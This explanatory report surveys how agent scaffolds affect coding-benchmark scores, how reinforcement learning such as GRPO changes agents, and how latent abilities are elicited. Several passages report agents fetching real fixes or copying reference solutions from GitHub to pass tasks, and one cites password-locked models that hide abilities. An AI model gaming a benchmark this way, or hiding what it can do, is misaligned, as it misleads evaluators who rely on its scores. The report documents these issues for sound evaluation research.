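Bjarnason and colleagues found that repeated runs of an unchanged system on SWE-bench Verified can differ by up to six points. A comparison of scaffolds therefore needs a control that runs the same model in the same scaffold again. Liu and Han built their study, *What Does a Harness Buy?* (October 2026), around this control.

One study ran seven models, from a small open Qwen model to Claude Opus 5.5, in three scaffolds that programmers use: Anthropic's Claude Code, the open-source OpenCode and the minimal mini-SWE-agent. All seven models attempted the 45 tasks in SWE-bench Verified that annotators had judged to need at least an hour of human work. Four models also attempted the benchmark's other tasks, of which 445 could be scored. The agents had no internet access, because in early runs with web access 71% of the DeepSeek and Qwen attempts fetched the real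 fix from GitHub.

No scaffold was consistently best. On the 45 hard tasks, the average differences between scaffolds were at most 1.5 points, and all were compatible with zero. The larger set allowed tighter bounds, and in eight of its twelve comparisons of two scaffolds on a single model, the 90% interval excluded a difference of more than 5 points. Averaged over the four models, Claude Code and mini-SWE-agent differed by 0.2 points, and the interval excluded a difference of more than 2 points. That bound applies only to the average, so the difference on a single model could be larger.

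Changing the scaffold also altered about as many individual results as a rerun. On the hard tasks, each changed the outcome of a median of 13% of tasks, while changing the model altered 26%. No scaffold seemed to win particular tasks reliably. Liu and Han checked this with two Qwen models by looking at the tasks on which two scaffolds got different results in both rounds. The same scaffold won both times on five of these tasks, and the winner changed on seven.

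A single run can mislead about the effect of the scaffold. In the same study, the three scaffolds finished within 0.2 points of one another in the first run with DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash on the larger set. In the second run, mini-SWE-agent scored 3.4 points below OpenCode, a statistically significant difference. With both runs combined, the difference shrank to 1.8 points and was no longer significant.

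There were two clear exceptions, both involving OpenCode. With Qwen3.8-27B on the larger set, OpenCode trailed the other scaffolds by 8 to 9 points. The likely cause is a limit on the length of a single model response. Claude Code prompts the model to continue when it hits the limit, but OpenCode does not. The limit ended 34 of OpenCode's attempts, and 33 of those failed. Raising it improved results on the affected tasks, but the improvement fell just short of statistical significance. With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash on the hard tasks, OpenCode led mini-SWE-agent by 14 points, solving 27 tasks in each of two runs, while mini-SWE-agent solved 21 and 20. On the larger set, the same model's scores with these two scaffolds were within two points of each other.

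OpenCode therefore had both the largest deficit and the largest lead in the study. The effect of the scaffold depends on the model, which statisticians call an interaction.

Scaffolds differed more in cost than in accuracy. With GLM-5.3-Flash on the hard tasks, a solved task cost 4.28 yuan in Claude Code and 1.36 yuan in OpenCode, with no detectable difference in the number solved. But with Claude Opus 5.5, the average cost per attempt differed by less than 10% between scaffolds. Claude Code sends about 16,600 tokens of instructions and tool descriptions with every step, while mini-SWE-agent sends only 800. With DeepSeek-V4-Flash, however, mini-SWE-agent used the most tokens because the model took 141 steps, compared with 104 in Claude Code.

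### Small differences on other tests

*SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern on a repaired set of 642 programming tasks. It tested three open models in the scaffolds mini-SWE-agent, OpenCode and Pi. The gap between the best and worst scaffold was 0.9 percentage points for GLM-5.3 and 1.7 for Kimi K3, but 7.5 for Inkling. Across all results, the task explained 32% of the variance in whether an attempt succeeded, the model 2.7% and the scaffold 0.3%. Most of the rest was variation from run to run. All the scores were between 84% and 98%, which left little room for a scaffold to help, so a harder benchmark might show a larger effect.

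METR's test used longer and more varied tasks. METR is a research organisation that measures an AI agent's time horizon, the length of task the agent can complete at a stated success rate. Task length is measured by how long a skilled human would take. METR normally uses two general scaffolds, ReAct and Triframe. ReAct is a simple loop of action and observation, while Triframe has copies of the model propose several actions and rate them before carrying one out. Sceptics suspected that models would have much longer horizons in products such as Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, because the developers had tuned these products for their own models.

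In February 2026, METR compared Claude Code with ReAct on Claude Opus 4.5, and Codex with Triframe on GPT-5. When it resampled the results many times, Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7% of the samples and Codex beat Triframe in 14.5%, so neither product had a significant advantage. Giving Claude Code four times as many tokens barely changed its result.

METR did not publish bounds on the difference, so this result doesn't establish that the scaffolds are equal. METR also describes its adaptations of the two products as rough. Both products are mostly used interactively, but the tests had no human user, and GPT-5 in Codex sometimes finished by offering more help instead of continuing to work. Still, the result makes it unlikely that METR had been missing a huge gain on these two models.

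### Are stronger models less sensitive?

Before collecting data for *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, Starace (2026) registered the prediction that a stronger model would cope with almost any reasonable scaffold. The narrower range of the newer Claude models on SWE-bench Verified seemed to fit this prediction. GAIA is a set of questions for a general assistant that require searching the web, reading files and combining several steps. Starace ran five models, with three attempts per question, in three scaffolds: ReAct, a scaffold that makes a full plan before acting, and a team of planner, actor and rater.

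A provider error spoiled many of the Claude models' attempts. Excluding those attempts, the gaps between each model's best and worst scaffolds were as follows.

| Model | Level 1 (easier) | Level 2 (harder) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 25 points | 26 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 13 | 22 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 3 | 28 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 6 | 17 |
| GPT-5.5 | 4 | 6 |

On the easier questions, the stronger Claude models were less sensitive to the choice of scaffold, but on the harder ones, Opus, the strongest of the three, had the largest gap. GPT-5.5 had a small gap at both levels. Sensitivity therefore seems to depend on model family and task difficulty as well as model strength.

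The 28-point gap for Opus is uncertain. It falls to 14 points if the spoiled attempts count as failures. The ReAct scaffold also had a different web tool and no text editor, while the other two scaffolds shared the same tools. In the combined analysis of both levels, those two gave Opus almost the same advantage over ReAct, so the tools may account for much of the gap. Starace also ran every model with its reasoning mode off, contrary to the registered plan. A scaffold that makes the model plan may help more when the model can't reason at length by itself.

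Haiku's scores are cleaner evidence that the structure of the loop can matter. On the easier questions, it scored 22.6% in the scaffold that plans first, clearly below its score in the planner-actor-rater scaffold, which had the same tools.

### Why the results differ

Scores in a grid of models and scaffolds differ for three reasons: some models do better on average, some scaffolds do better on average, and some pairs do better or worse than those averages predict. Zhang et al. and Dan et al. both published scores complete enough to calculate how much of the variation comes from each.

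| Share of the variance between scores | Zhang and colleagues | Dan and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Model | 3% | 80% |
| Scaffold | 88% | 9% |
| Interaction | 9% | 11% |

(The shares for Dan and colleagues are larger than the percentages they report because the table leaves out the variance due to tasks and to individual runs.)

These opposite results follow largely from which models and scaffolds each study compared, so neither ratio describes scaffolds and models in general. Zhang and colleagues picked three models because they were nearly tied on a coding leaderboard, then built scaffolds that ranged from simple to elaborate. Dan and colleagues used three established scaffolds and included one clearly weaker model, Inkling.

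The factor of 7.8 is also unreliable because the models' scores were so close. If 7 to 13% of outcomes change between reruns, as in the data from Liu and Han, chance alone would produce a variance of roughly 1 to 2 squared points between three identical models in this grid. The measured variance between models averaged 2.4, so most of it could be noise, and dividing by such a small number makes the ratio large. The gain from the minimal to the full scaffold is more certain, since all three models improved by at least 8.5 points. Retries, compression and checks can therefore help a bare loop, even if finished products that have already solved such problems differ little from each other.

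HAL's gaps of 34 and 48 points are far too large to attribute to chance. With a few dozen tasks, chance can easily produce a difference of several points, and Liu and Han calculate that a test with 45 tasks would detect a true difference of 13 points only about half the time. More plausibly, HAL's general scaffold suited code repair badly, at least for these models. A poor connection between a scaffold and a benchmark can have an effect this large. In *Claw-SWE-bench* (2026), which Liu and Han cite, one scaffold scored 19.1% with a minimal adapter to the benchmark and 73.4% with a full one.

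A scaffold with web tools could also outscore one without them simply because the agent can look up the answers. While repairing SWE-Bench Pro, Dan and colleagues found that a leading model had copied reference solutions from GitHub on 351 of the tasks it solved. When they blocked GitHub, the model solved only 237 of those tasks.

Differences in memory explain much of the gap on ARC-AGI-3, but they seem to matter less in code repair. Mini-SWE-agent never compresses its history, so a long attempt can fill the model's context window. This ended 11 of 45 attempts by Qwen3.8-27B on the hard tasks, but the model failed most of those tasks in the other scaffolds too. The effect can be large when the context window is smaller. *Same model, different harness* (Lewis, 2026), cited by Liu and Han, found that managing the context nearly doubled a small model's score when it could see only 20,000 tokens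 at a time.

### Models trained inside one scaffold

Training can also make a model dependent on a scaffold. Developers of open models commonly fine-tune them on successful runs recorded in OpenHands, an open-source scaffold. *DCAS* (Thangarajah, Chen and Hassan, 2026) tested such models on SWE-bench Verified in other scaffolds, along with the instruction-following models they were fine-tuned from.

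| Model | OpenHands | mini-SWE-agent | Claude Code | OpenCode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-A3B (base) | 25.2% | 14.0% | 26.8% | 27.6% |
| Nebius-SWE-Rebench-30B | 49.7% | 20.4% | 46.0% | 35.8% |
| Qwen3-32B (base) | 29.0% | 8.0% | 23.2% | 18.4% |
| SWE-Lego-Qwen3-32B | 52.6% | 37.6% | 44.2% | 8.4% |

The Nebius model scored 29 points lower in mini-SWE-agent than in OpenHands. SWE-Lego lost 44 points in OpenCode, but mainly because OpenCode couldn't parse the format of its tool calls, so the drop is weak evidence about its programming skill.

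Thangarajah and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning causes the dependence on the scaffold, since the base models' scores vary by fewer points. The percentage drops support this less clearly, because Qwen3-32B loses 72% of its score between OpenHands and mini-SWE-agent without fine-tuning, while the fine-tuned Nebius model loses 59%. The evidence is stronger that the measured benefit of fine-tuning depends on the scaffold used in the test. Fine-tuning added 24.5 points to the Nebius model's score in OpenHands but only 6.4 in mini-SWE-agent. Some of that difference may arise because the fine-tuned models' OpenHands scores are published figures and not from the researchers' own runs.

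They also fine-tuned a Qwen coding model on 576 successful runs recorded in Claude Code. Its score rose by 10.0 points in Claude Code, 3.8 in mini-SWE-agent and 1.6 in OpenCode. They interpret the two smaller gains as evidence of a planning skill that transfers between scaffolds. Some of it may transfer, but both gains are within the range of variation between reruns, and most of the improvement did not carry over.

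Gundlach and colleagues suggest that Anthropic could gain a similar advantage by training Claude inside Claude Code, and that outside developers would struggle to copy it. Code repair results show little sign of this so far. Claude Opus 5.5 solved 36, 37 and 36 of the hard tasks in three runs with Claude Code, compared with 37 in mini-SWE-agent and 38 in OpenCode. On the larger set, Claude Code led by about two points, but the difference was not significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Leading models may be more adaptable because their training covers a wider range of tools, though their developers publish too little to check this. Varied training isn't always enough, at least in smaller models. Qwen3-32B-Nex-N1, whose training runs came in many formats, scored 50.8% in Claude Code and 15.6% in mini-SWE-agent.

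## What does reinforcement learning change in an agent, and how large were the gains?

Reinforcement learning changes a model's weights, whereas a scaffold changes what the model sees and which actions it can take. After this training, the model tends to act differently even when it sees the same text. The model learns from its own attempts, unlike the models fine-tuned on recorded OpenHands runs. The best evidence on the effects of reinforcement learning comes from open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights and often state which model a training run started from.

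### One round of training

Many developers of open models use Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a method that the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). Suppose a developer uses the leap-year repair as a training task. The model attempts the repair eight times from the same starting state, with some randomness in its choice of words so that the attempts differ. The repository's tests then give each attempt a reward of 1 if it passes and 0 if it fails. The algorithm compares each reward with the rest of the group:

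advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

If two of the eight attempts pass, the group mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75), or about 0.433. Each success has an advantage of 0.75/0.433, about +1.73, and each failure has −0.25/0.433, about −0.58. (This standard deviation divides by eight. A program that divides by seven, as statisticians do for samples, gets +1.62 and −0.54, and *OR Else* (2026) notes that the estimate depends on this convention.)

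The algorithm then adjusts the weights to make tokens in successful attempts more likely and those in failed attempts less likely, in proportion to the advantage. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that every token in an attempt gets the same advantage. The adjusted model makes attempts at other tasks, and the cycle repeats, often for thousands of rounds.

Two brakes keep a single round from changing the model too much. Let ρ be a token's probability under the adjusted model divided by its probability when the model wrote it, and let *A* be the advantage. For each token, the algorithm maximises

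min(ρ*A*, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)*A*)

where "clip" keeps ρ within the stated range. With ε = 0.2, for example, a successful attempt stops pushing a token upwards once its probability has risen by 20%. The other brake is a penalty for drifting away from a reference copy of the model.

An older method, Proximal Policy Optimization, evaluates attempts using a second network that predicts the reward and is usually about as large as the model itself. GRPO uses the group's mean reward instead, which saves a lot of memory but means that the algorithm learns only from differences within a group.

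### Groups that give no signal

| Successes out of 8 | Advantage of each success | Advantage of each failure |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0 |
| 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 2 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 4 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 | 0 | – |

A single success among seven failures gets the largest push, which not every developer wants. In *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), DeepSeek subtracts the group mean from each reward but does not divide by the standard deviation, so a lone success gets +0.875.

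If all eight attempts fail or all eight succeed, every reward equals the mean. The formula would then divide zero by zero, so programs add a small constant to the denominator, which makes every advantage zero. The training program in *Rewarding the Unlikely* (2025) discards such attempts and collects more until it has enough with a nonzero advantage.

This is a serious problem for long tasks. If a repair takes 50 independent steps and all must succeed, an agent that gets each step right 90% of the time succeeds at least once in only 4% of its groups of eight attempts. At 95% per step, the figure is 47%. A modest improvement from another source can therefore make a task useful for training when it was almost useless before.

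Developers can get more signal in several ways. One is to make more attempts at each task. At a success rate of 1%, 92% of groups of eight attempts contain only failures, compared with 53% of groups of 64, the size that Nvidia uses in *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026). Another is to choose tasks of suitable difficulty. The Qwen developers' *SWE-Universe* (2026) describes trying every task with the starting model first and removing those that are too hard or too easy. Developers can also start by training the model to imitate successful runs. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning for Long-Horizon Tool-Using Agents* (2026) describes fine-tuning small models on 1,198 successful runs by a stronger model before reinforcement learning starts.

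Partial rewards can also help get training started. The survey of agentic reinforcement learning by Zhang and colleagues allows for separate rewards for progress and completion. Suppose all eight repairs fail, but one fixes half of the broken tests and earns 0.5. Its advantage is +2.65, the same as a complete success would get among seven failures, because dividing by the standard deviation removes the scale of the rewards. So until an attempt succeeds, the standard formula reinforces a half-finished repair as strongly as it would reinforce a complete one.

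Reinforcement learning can work even when an agent rarely succeeds at first. In *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?*, Xi, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained two small, instruction-tuned Qwen models in five simulated environments, including TextCraft, where the agent crafts items as in the game Minecraft. The model with 3 billion parameters initially solved only 2.3% of the hard TextCraft tasks. It solved 42.2% of them after training on hard tasks alone, and 49.4% after training on easy tasks alone. The 7-billion-parameter model started at 16.0% and improved more after training on hard tasks (to 57.3%) than on easy ones (to 47.4%). This pattern is consistent with the weaker model having far fewer successes to learn from on hard tasks, but differences of seven to ten points between training runs could also be partly chance.

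### Attempts with many tool calls

When GRPO trains on an agent's attempt, it changes the probability of only the model's actions, since the model did not write the search results or error messages. In the simplest version, a single reward at the end applies to everything the model wrote. If the leap-year repair succeeds after 50 steps, training reinforces all 50, including a pointless search. If it fails because of one bad edit, training also discourages the 49 sensible steps.

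Comparing attempts corrects much of this. Suppose the model ran the tests before finishing in both successful attempts and in one of the six failures. The advantages of those three attempts add up to 2 × 1.73 − 0.58, or about +2.9, so running the tests becomes more likely. If the model opened the same file in all eight attempts, the advantages cancel out, and training barely changes how often it opens that file. Training can therefore strengthen habits such as checking results, recovering from errors, persisting after a failed search or choosing a suitable tool, as long as the model already shows them sometimes and does so more often when it succeeds. Nobody has to identify the useful habits in advance, but the algorithm can only distinguish a habit that causes success from one that merely accompanies it by averaging over many attempts.

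Xi and colleagues give an example of better tool use. They trained a model in SearchQA, where the agent answers questions with a search engine, and tested it in WebShop, where it has to find a product on a simulated shopping site. Before training, the model tended to paste the whole instruction into the shop's search bar and then pick irrelevant items. Afterward, it searched for the key details and chose the right product.

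Training doesn't always make an agent more persistent. In BabyAI, a simple grid world, training on easy tasks cut the smaller model's average number of turns from 10.8 to 4.2, because it learned more direct routes. Trained agents also don't reliably check their work. Xi and colleagues had another model classify the trained agents' failures, and in every setting more than 10% of them involved "confirmation bias", in which the agent was overconfident and didn't verify its work.

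### DeepSeek-V3 and R1

A mathematics result in *DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025) changed many researchers' minds. DeepSeek-AI started from DeepSeek-V3-Base, a model that had only been pre-trained, and applied GRPO without first showing it any worked solutions. The training questions covered mathematics, programming competitions, science and logic. The reward depended on whether the final answer was correct and whether the model had put its reasoning and answer in the required places. Each of the 10,400 training steps used 16 attempts at each of 32 questions, about 5.3 million attempts in all.

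The resulting model, R1-Zero, scored 77.9% on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a competition for strong high-school students, up from 15.6% at the start of training. The run took 101,000 GPU-hours on Nvidia H800 chips, which DeepSeek values at $202,000. Pre-training took 2,664,000 GPU-hours, according to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), so the reinforcement learning needed less than 4% as much computing time.

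According to the research institute Epoch AI, this was surprising because earlier attempts to improve language models' reasoning, with methods such as tree search, had only modest success, even though researchers knew that reinforcement learning could master games such as Go. Here, a simple reward for correct answers worked on a small budget, and DeepSeek published the method.

The model's behaviour changed along with its score. Its answers grew from hundreds to thousands of tokens. Words associated with reflection, such as "mistake", "verify" and "check", became five to seven times as frequent. "Wait" was nearly absent early in training and surged after step 8,000. These counts fit the idea that training strengthened the model's ability to check its work, although a model can write "wait" without finding an error. At step 8,200, DeepSeek doubled the maximum length of an attempt, and both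 the score and answer length jumped.

The 62-point gain depends on a low starting point. V3-Base had never learned to answer questions in the required format, so 15.6% probably understates what it could have scored after light instruction training. DeepSeek-V3, the instruction-tuned version, scored 39.2%, but it isn't a clean baseline either, because it was trained partly on reasoning produced by R1-series models. V3-Base's pre-training data may also have included some of the test problems, and DeepSeek acknowledges that it included answers written by OpenAI's models. V3-Base would have seen both before reinforcement learning began, so neither explains the gain by itself, though reinforcement learning might have brought out abilities the model had gained from them. On a 2024 Chinese mathematics competition held after the cutoff for V3-Base's training data, R1-Zero scored 88.1% and V3 scored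 43.2%.

None of this made R1 a much better agent straight away.

| Test | V3 | R1-Zero | R1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 39.2% | 77.9% | 79.8% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 42.0% | 43.2% | 49.2% |
| Aider-Polyglot (code editing) | 49.6% | 12.2% | 53.3% |

DeepSeek trained R1, the version for users, with both imitation and reinforcement learning. R1 could not use tools, and DeepSeek tested its code repairs in Agentless, a scaffold with fixed stages. R1-Zero's poor result in code editing shows that a model can reason better on competition problems without becoming competent at practical work. R1 did better on that test, and most of the improvement came before its final round of reinforcement learning, after DeepSeek added software-engineering examples for it to imitate.

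DeepSeek says the gains in software were small because it did little reinforcement learning on software tasks, where checking a repair takes a long time. Epoch AI says more generally that reinforcement learning works best where a program can check answers easily.

OpenAI's o1 came out before R1 and showed a similar jump. In DeepSeek's comparison, o1 scored 79.2% on AIME 2024, compared with 9.3% for GPT-4o, and 48.9% on SWE-bench Verified, compared with 38.8% for GPT-4o. But outsiders can't separate the effects of pre-training, imitation and reinforcement learning in closed models, so o1 and its successors are weaker evidence of how much reinforcement learning contributed.

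### Gains on agent tasks

Later developers applied reinforcement learning to agents directly. In the following cases the starting model is known, and in each it already followed instructions.

| Starting model | Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | SWE-bench Multilingual | about 32% | 42.0% |
| Qwen3-32B (to SA-SWE-32B) | SWE-bench Verified, in OpenHands | 29.0% | 39.4% |
| Qwen3-32B (to DeepSWE-preview) | SWE-bench Verified, in R2E-Gym | 23.9% | 34.4% |
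| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | WebShop, in a ReAct loop | 28.6 | 86.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | ALFWorld, in a ReAct loop | 26.6 | 92.0 |

The first result comes from *SWE-Universe*, in which the agent repaired code in several programming languages. Each attempt allowed up to 200 turns and 128,000 tokens of context, and the agent earned a reward only if its repair passed the tests. The 42.0% is the highest point on the training curve, so chance may have inflated it slightly.

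*SWE-Master* (2026) compares open software agents and lists SA-SWE-32B as trained with reinforcement learning and no imitation stage. Thangarajah and colleagues measured the starting model's 29.0% in the same scaffold, so its score and SA-SWE-32B's come from different laboratories and possibly different step limits. DeepSWE-preview is the model whose gain disappeared at temperature zero in the work by Bjarnason and colleagues.

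Each of the three software comparisons has a weakness, but all show a gain of about ten points. This improvement is real but much smaller than the jump on AIME.

Imitation can produce gains similar to or larger than those from reinforcement learning. The best model in *SWE-Master*, with 32 billion parameters, scored 61.4% after imitation followed by reinforcement learning. A competitor, daVinci-Dev-32B, reached 56.1% with additional mid-stage training and imitation but no reinforcement learning. The models differ in too many ways to attribute the five-point gap to reinforcement learning alone, but a high score from an open software agent does not prove that reinforcement learning produced it.

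Xi and colleagues reported the gains of 58 and 65 points. They tested each agent in the environment where it had trained. Their models made eight attempts at each training task, with at most 10 turns in WebShop and 30 in ALFWorld, a text simulation of household chores. ALFWorld accepts only exact commands and returns "Nothing happens" for every invalid one, so an untrained model can fail without learning what it did wrong. Much of the gain there probably comes from learning the environment's commands and routines. Real code repositories vary far more than ALFWorld, which may explain the smaller gains in software.

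Many of the most capable open agents can't be used to isolate the effect of reinforcement learning, because their developers changed several things at once. *QUEST* (2026), for example, describes research agents that search the web and write cited reports. Their developers combined further training on text with imitation, reinforcement learning and a new way of managing context.

### How much computation the training used

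DeepSeek's figures give the clearest public picture of how post-training has grown. Post-training for V3, in December 2024, took 5,000 chip-hours, about 0.2% of the time spent on pre-training. That excludes the chip-hours spent on the R1-series model whose reasoning V3 was trained to imitate. Post-training for R1, a month later, took 147,000 chip-hours, or 5.5%, including R1-Zero and the creation of training examples. In December 2025, *DeepSeek-V3.2* reported a post-training budget of more than 10% of the pre-training cost, and attributed part of the gap between open models and the leading closed ones to insufficient post-training.

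These percentages include imitation as well as reinforcement learning, and leave out smaller trial runs. Still, they show that reinforcement learning cost little compared with pre-training when it produced its most famous result, and that developers then spent more on it. Epoch AI cited an early estimate of about $1 million for R1's reinforcement learning. DeepSeek later reported that all of R1's post-training cost $294,000. Epoch AI expected companies to increase this spending by another few orders of magnitude, which would make reinforcement learning a major cost of building a model. DeepSeek's published share has only about doubled since R1, and companies with closed models rarely publish comparable figures.

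Training agents takes more computing and time per attempt. In one training step, Nvidia's agent makes 1,024 attempts, each with up to 200 turns and 256,000 tokens of context. If every attempt used its full context, a step would involve about 16 times as much text as an R1-Zero step at its original length limit. Each attempt also needs a working copy of the software and time to run its tests.

A university laboratory can still afford small reinforcement learning runs. The recipe in *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning for Long-Horizon Tool-Using Agents* runs the model through 1,000 invented travel-planning tasks five times, with eight attempts at each task per pass, for a total of 40,000 attempts with up to 60 tool calls each. Training a 7-billion-parameter model this way takes 16 Nvidia A100 chips.

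Reinforcement learning can raise an agent's score without a larger model, but the size of the gain also depends partly on how much computation went into pre-training. Before reinforcement learning, the developers of the coding model Composer 2 gave its starting model, Kimi K2.5, extra pre-training on code. They tested the effect of extra pre-training on a smaller Qwen model, using three different amounts of computation. The *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) found that the better a version predicted text after the extra pre-training, the more reward it earned after the same number of reinforcement-learning steps.

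### Transfer to unfamiliar environments

An agent trained in one environment may have learned general habits, or only how that environment works. To check, Xi and colleagues trained a separate copy of each model in each of the five environments, then tested every copy in all five. These are the average scores for the 7-billion-parameter model.

| Trained in | WebShop | SearchQA | TextCraft | ALFWorld | BabyAI |
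|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 28.6 | 31.2 | 33.6 | 26.6 | 67.0 |
| WebShop | 86.5 | 33.3 | 40.8 | 24.1 | 79.2 |
| SearchQA | 47.1 | 46.1 | 35.3 | 16.8 | 80.3 |
| TextCraft | 38.3 | 32.2 | 80.9 | 31.5 | 78.0 |
| ALFWorld | 34.3 | 29.6 | 36.1 | 92.0 | 72.9 |
| BabyAI | 10.3 | 29.4 | 39.3 | 28.1 | 88.8 |

Reinforcement learning raised the score by an average of 41.5 points in the environment used for training and 3.4 points in other environments. For the smaller model, the averages were 50.7 and 3.3, so in both cases less than a tenth of the gain carried over.

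The small average gain was spread unevenly across environments. About 60% of the larger model's total gain in unfamiliar environments came from BabyAI, which lists the available actions at each step and requires little background knowledge. Average transfer was almost zero on SearchQA and slightly negative on ALFWorld, which Xi and colleagues attribute to the strict rules and sparse feedback in these two environments.

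Transfer succeeded most clearly between similar tasks. Training on SearchQA raised the WebShop score by 18.5 points, because both involve searching. However, an agent trained in ALFWorld got stuck on SearchQA, repeating nearly identical searches and getting the same results. The agent trained on SearchQA had learned to make its queries more specific after a failure. Persistence seems to have helped only when the agent also had a skill suited to the task.

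Training in one environment can also hurt performance in another. After training in BabyAI, the larger model's WebShop score fell from 28.6 to 10.3. The proposed explanation is that the agent came to depend on BabyAI's list of available actions and struggled without it. This is plausible, and some fine-tuned coding models similarly lost performance outside the scaffold they had trained in. But the same training raised the smaller model's WebShop score from 15.3 to 28.4, so dependence on the list can't fully explain the results.

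Transfer within an environment was much better. The larger model trained only on easy WebShop tasks, yet its score on the hard ones rose from 17.4 to 77.5. An agent can therefore improve greatly on difficult tasks it wasn't trained on, as long as the commands and setting stay the same.

Developers can also train an agent in several environments. When Xi and colleagues trained the larger model in WebShop and then in TextCraft, it scored 82.5 in TextCraft, slightly above the 80.9 from training there alone, and its WebShop score barely changed. Agents trained in all five environments in sequence did about as well as those trained on a mixture. Training in more environments gives an agent more skills, but doesn't guarantee that it will do better in a new one. For instance, adding BabyAI after TextCraft lowered an agent's score in WebShop, where it hadn't trained, from 38.3 to 23.0.

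These experiments used small models and at most five environments. For DeepSeek-V3.2, DeepSeek generated more than 1,800 environments and 85,000 tasks, and says they substantially improved how well the model generalises. Such variety might lead a model to learn strategies that work under many different rules, but it also makes it more likely that a supposedly new task resembles one from training. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* reports that reinforcement learning on code repair without an agent loop also improved the model's repairs as an agent. This is some evidence of transfer, but both settings involve the same kind of programming problem, so it is closer to the transfer from SearchQA to WebShop than to success in an entirely unfamiliar environment.

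## How can one test whether an ability was already in the model?

Reinforcement learning raised a small agent's score in ALFWorld from 26.6 to 92.0. The training may have taught the agent new household routines, or it may only have made routines the model already knew more likely. The scores are consistent with both explanations. To distinguish between them, researchers can give the model from before reinforcement learning many attempts at the tasks, or train it on a few examples. They check these methods on models in which they have deliberately hidden an ability. The conclusion from such a test depends on how one defines "the model can do it".

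### Three meanings of "the model can do it"

Applied to the leap-year repair, the phrase can mean that:

- the weights give a correct repair some probability, however tiny;
- the model produces a correct repair within a feasible budget of elicitation, which is any effort to make a model show the ability it has, such as better prompts, repeated attempts or light training;
- the whole system of model, tools and scaffold produces a correct repair.

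A tiny probability of a correct output is almost no evidence that an ability was already in the model. At each step, a language model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, usually with the softmax formula, which never yields exactly zero. Unless the sampling settings cut off unlikely tokens, the model can output almost any string, and so can a network with random weights. Suppose a correct repair is 100 tokens long and the model gives each right token a one-in-ten chance. The chance of the whole repair is then 10^−100, and at a billion attempts a second the expected wait is more than 10^83 years. Li and Liu (2026), in *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training*, reject defining an existing ability as any nonzero probability of success for the same reason.

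The idea of latent ability is useful only if someone could bring the ability out with acceptable effort. Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024), in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, define a model as having an ability if some reasonable prompt brings it out. A prompt that supplies the ability itself is not reasonable. For example, a prompt to translate French words may ask the model to imitate a professional translator, but it may not include a French–English dictionary. Under this definition, it is hard to prove that a model lacks an ability, because someone may yet find a better prompt.

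Whether a scaffold adds ability depends on what "ability" means. GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public ARC-AGI-3 games nearly tripled when OpenAI changed how the scaffold handled history. If a model has an ability whenever its chance of success is above zero, the scaffold added nothing, since Sol could always have produced the winning moves. If ability means what elicitation can bring out, it was probably in the weights already, because the scaffold only gave Sol its own text back. But the model and scaffold together did gain an ability, since they won levels that the old system could not win in practice.

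When a scaffold includes a ready-made planner, however, a win doesn't show whether the model could have planned the same moves itself. Schema's breadth-first search, like the dictionary in the prompt, supplies part of the solution. GPT-6 Astra wrote its own path-finder, which is evidence that the ability was within the model's reach, provided that the budget includes a code interpreter.

### Repeated attempts

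The simplest way to look for an ability within reach is to let the model try again. Pass@k is the probability that at least one of *k* independent attempts at a task succeeds. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*

| Success rate per attempt | 8 attempts | 64 attempts | 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.8% | 6% | 63% |
| 1% | 8% | 47% | nearly 100% |
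| 2% | 15% | 73% | nearly 100% |
| 10% | 57% | 99.9% | nearly 100% |

A model that fails a task 98% of the time will therefore probably solve it at least once in 64 attempts.

In practice nobody knows *p*. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, introduced the standard estimator. The tester makes *n* attempts, at least as many as *k*, and counts *c* successes:

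pass@k ≈ 1 − C(*n* − *c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*)

Here C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* items from *a*. The fraction is the chance that *k* attempts, drawn from the *n* without putting any back, are all failures. With 4 successes in 200 attempts, the estimate of pass@64 is 79%. Putting the observed 2% into the simpler formula gives 73%, and Chen and colleagues found that this shortcut underestimates pass@*k* on average. The curve flattens as *p* rises, so a count that is low by chance lowers the result more than a count that is high by chance raises it.

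*Beyond Pass@k* (2026) points out that the estimator assumes that the attempts are independent and that *n* is reasonably large relative to *k*. The attempts are not independent if an agent carries notes from one to the next.

An average score can hide how a system's ability is spread across tasks. *Planning In Natural Language Improves LLM Search For Code Generation* (2024) gives an example of two systems attempting the same three problems. The first solves them with probabilities of 0.1%, 70% and 90%, and the second with 5%, 10% and 25%. On a single attempt, the first system averages 53% and the second 13%. With 100 attempts, the second reaches nearly 100%, while the first reaches only 70% because it almost never solves the first problem. Pass@k at large *k* thus measures how many tasks lie inside a system's capability boundary, the set of tasks it can solve at least once within a stated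 budget of attempts and steps. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* uses pass@k this way to compare models before and after training.

When *k* is large, a model can also succeed by luck. A model that guesses at random among four options has a pass@64 of almost 100%, so pass@64 is useless for multiple-choice questions. A model is much less likely to produce a correct code repair by chance, but some wrong repairs will pass a weak set of tests, and more attempts make this more likely.

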